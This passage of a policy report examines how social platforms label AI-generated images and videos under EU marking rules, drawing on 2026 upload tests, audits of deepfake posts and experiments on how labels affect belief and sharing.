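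Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI (*AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*). Every platform except Instagram had improved. The result depended on the generator, the platform and the device used for the upload.

The first test after the marking rule took effect dates from 21 September 2026. Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 files with ten AI tools, posted them on four platforms from a new account and checked for labels 24 hours later. The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%.

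| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each | Not tested |

The change at Instagram is too large to be chance, though some of it may come from the use of different generators. The other differences could easily be chance, since a single upload moves YouTube's result by more than 12 points. The overall figure slightly understates how often platforms recognised marks, because two of the files, from the company Luma, had a visible logo but no machine-readable mark. Without them, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%.

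Many of the remaining failures seem to come from incompatible metadata. In March, IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* traced missing labels to differences in which metadata each platform reads. Meta's generator used an ordinary metadata field, which LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube apparently ignored, while Google and OpenAI put the same information in C2PA records. Pinterest could read OpenAI's version of those records but not Google's. IPTC recommends that generators write the information in both places. By September, all four platforms labelled every file from Google's Gemini. But TikTok missed both files from OpenAI, and YouTube, which had labelled all of OpenAI's content in March, missed the one OpenAI video in the test.

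Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded the posts where they could. Most of the original metadata was gone, but Google's and OpenAI's detection tools could still find their companies' signals. This supports the Code's requirement for two layers, because the watermark was still detectable after most of the metadata was lost. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded files, so another platform could read it later.

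Even when a platform labels AI content, the label can be hard to see. Only 60% of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on Instagram were directly visible, compared with 82% on YouTube and all of them on TikTok and X. If the same 60% applied to their test uploads, about half of the Instagram uploads would have had a label visible without tapping.

The September test took place during the transition period, when providers of older systems didn't yet have to mark anything. Repeating it in 2027 would test the rule better, especially with several accounts and more files.

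### Labels on ordinary posts

Audits of existing posts come closer to what people see than tests in which researchers upload files with intact marks, because ordinary users may have edited or re-recorded their files. In 2025, AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates platforms, found labels on about half of the posts with AI imagery among TikTok's top search results. On Instagram the share was 23%, but that figure is based on only 13 posts.

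Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from four platforms in late August 2026 and examined 500 of them by hand. Some of their search terms were linked to public risks, such as "war" and "migrants", and others were words such as "deepfake". Among 400 posts found with the risk-related terms, they identified 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) had a platform label. Across both sets of posts, the deepfakes with a known view count had a median of 160,000 views.

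The low rate doesn't show that providers broke Article 50(2), because many of the posts came from older systems or from before August. The rate also includes labels that creators added themselves, which made up about 40% of all AI labels on Instagram and TikTok.

Platforms can also act on a mark without displaying it, for example by showing the post to fewer people. Sekwenz examined the EU database in which platforms report their moderation decisions. By April 2026, it contained 153 million entries for synthetic media, including about 130 million removals, 19 million demotions and 1.4 million labels. These figures are a poor measure of how often platforms use marks, because an entry can concern synthetic media that broke some other rule, and platforms may add labels without reporting them.

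### How a label changes what people believe

The experiments on AI labels used visible notices, so they show how a mark could affect people if a platform displayed it. Their results differ on some points, but in most experiments a label made people more doubtful of the labelled item.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 Instagram users in Germany twelve posts each, half with real photographs and half with AI-generated or AI-altered images. One group saw no labels. For the other two groups, three of the six AI images had a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event had really happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Each label lowered the rating by about 0.09. An earlier US experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues found an effect about half as large for the "AI-generated" label.

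A label about origin can also mislead, since true posts can have AI illustrations and false posts can have real photographs. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested all four combinations with 1,354 people in the EU and the US. The table compares the people who saw labels with those who saw none:

| Post | Effect of labels on judgements |
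|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | More people correctly rejected it |
| True claim, AI image | Fewer people correctly believed it |
| False claim, real photograph | Fewer people correctly rejected it |
| True claim, real photograph | No clear difference |

Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI images slightly more often when the image had a label (84.9%) than when it didn't (82.1%). But overall, participants who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They scored 0.41 on a measure where 0 means guessing, compared with 0.47 for those without labels, and the difference was barely statistically significant. Participants who saw partly wrong labels still relied on them.

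People in such a study know they have to judge whether posts are true, and they already rejected most of the false ones. On a real feed, where nobody asks them to check, a label might do more to make them stop and think, or they might scroll past it.

Labels on text give different results. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), half of a representative sample of UK adults saw an article with an AI label. They rated it less accurate and were less interested in the policy it described, but they supported the policy as much as the other half did. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding from an experiment with 1,601 Americans. This makes sense because an argument can convince people whoever wrote it, while a picture of an event loses its value as evidence if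 a machine invented it. Marks on text may therefore do little to reduce persuasion, even if every reader sees them.

A study in the journal JCOM found that an AI label made scientific misinformation more credible and correct information less credible, according to The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible*. The gain in credibility for misinformation contradicts the results for images, perhaps because readers think of a machine as neutral on scientific facts but not as a witness to events.

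Evidence on sharing is mixed too. The research review in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports that labels that only state a post's origin barely change whether people intend to engage with it, and that warnings about harm do more to discourage sharing. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), an experiment with 105 people, participants found more detailed labels more transparent, but the detail didn't affect engagement. But Uuk quotes Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge as saying engagement drops significantly once people know that AI made something. If that is right, platforms and creators that earn money from engagement have a reason to keep labels inconspicuous.

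### What people infer from a missing label

Platforms miss many AI posts, so what people conclude from a missing label matters. Research on fact-checking has found that when only some false headlines carry a warning, people find the others more believable, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

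Pawelczyk and colleagues tested for the same effect with AI labels. People who had seen a label rated later unlabelled images 0.019 higher on average, about a fifth of the label's direct effect. That average combines an increase of 0.024 for real photographs with one of 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, and the smaller increase could be chance.

The difference matters because more trust in real photographs is a benefit, while more trust in undetected fakes is a harm. The experiment found more trust in real photographs. It did not find more trust in undetected fakes, but it was too small to rule that out. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found no increase in belief for true claims with real photographs, but they did find one for false claims with real photographs, such as an old picture of a riot with a new caption. An AI label can't prevent this kind of deception, and their results suggest that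 labelling may make it slightly easier.

### Will deceivers simply use unmarked tools?

Many critics object that marks identify AI-generated content only when its creators aren't trying to hide where it came from. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) similarly notes that systems for tracing origin fail when people run open-source tools on their own computers. People who use a mainstream service can try to remove its marks.

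There is some indirect evidence that people with something to hide remove the marks or use unmarked tools. In the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, platforms labelled deepfakes less often when the posts concerned public risks than when they came from searches for AI-related words. However, people who write "made with AI" under a video are also more likely to switch on the label themselves, which could produce the same pattern.

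The other side can point to Sora, whose videos carried signed metadata and a visible logo. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) reports that deceptive videos surged on the main platforms within two months of Sora's launch, according to experts who track them, and that AI videos had already appeared in Russia's campaign against Ukraine. So deceivers used a convenient mainstream tool even though unmarked ones were available. But services for removing Sora's logo soon appeared, and the report of a surge rests on the experts' impression rather than a count.

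Many deceivers are also less determined than the objection assumes. Rijsbosch and colleagues found Gemini's small logo on 14 of the 141 posts they classified as AI-generated or 3D-rendered. Not all of these posts were deceptive, but nobody had cropped out even this visible mark. A fake can also start as a joke, such as a marked comedy clip of a burning station that someone else reposts as news. The watermark may still be there because the clip's maker had no reason to remove it.

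Most synthetic content plausibly comes from a few mainstream services, given that Google alone had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May. That figure doesn't give Google's share of the total, and mainstream services' share of deceptive posts could be much lower. A state-backed group can easily run its own model, but someone who wants to embarrass a neighbour will probably use whatever app is on their phone.

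Marks can help investigators even if viewers never see them. In the September upload test, some watermarks survived the platforms' processing, so a journalist who downloads an unlabelled post may still be able to detect one with the provider's tool. A match quickly shows that AI was involved, but EBU Spotlight advises treating detectors as a first check and still using traditional verification.

Marks could also help researchers measure the spread of AI content more accurately and with less work. When two members of Rijsbosch's team independently judged the same post, they agreed 83% of the time on whether it was generated or manipulated, and they may have missed the most convincing fakes. With marks, researchers would identify some of these with more certainty.

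Companies that train AI models may want to use the marks to keep AI-generated material out of their data. Imperfect marks work well for this, since each false alarm discards only one document and each missed mark lets in only one. But a company needs access to other providers' detectors at a scale that public tools don't allow, and platforms have removed the metadata from many of the files. It is reasonable to expect a benefit, but no measurements yet show one.

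The dispute over malicious users depends largely on what share of deceptive AI content carries a mark when people first see it, which is unknown. Fact-checkers could estimate this share for images by running a year's confirmed fakes through the public detectors. The result would understate how many deceivers use mainstream tools, because some of them remove the marks, but it would show how many of the fakes platforms could have labelled.
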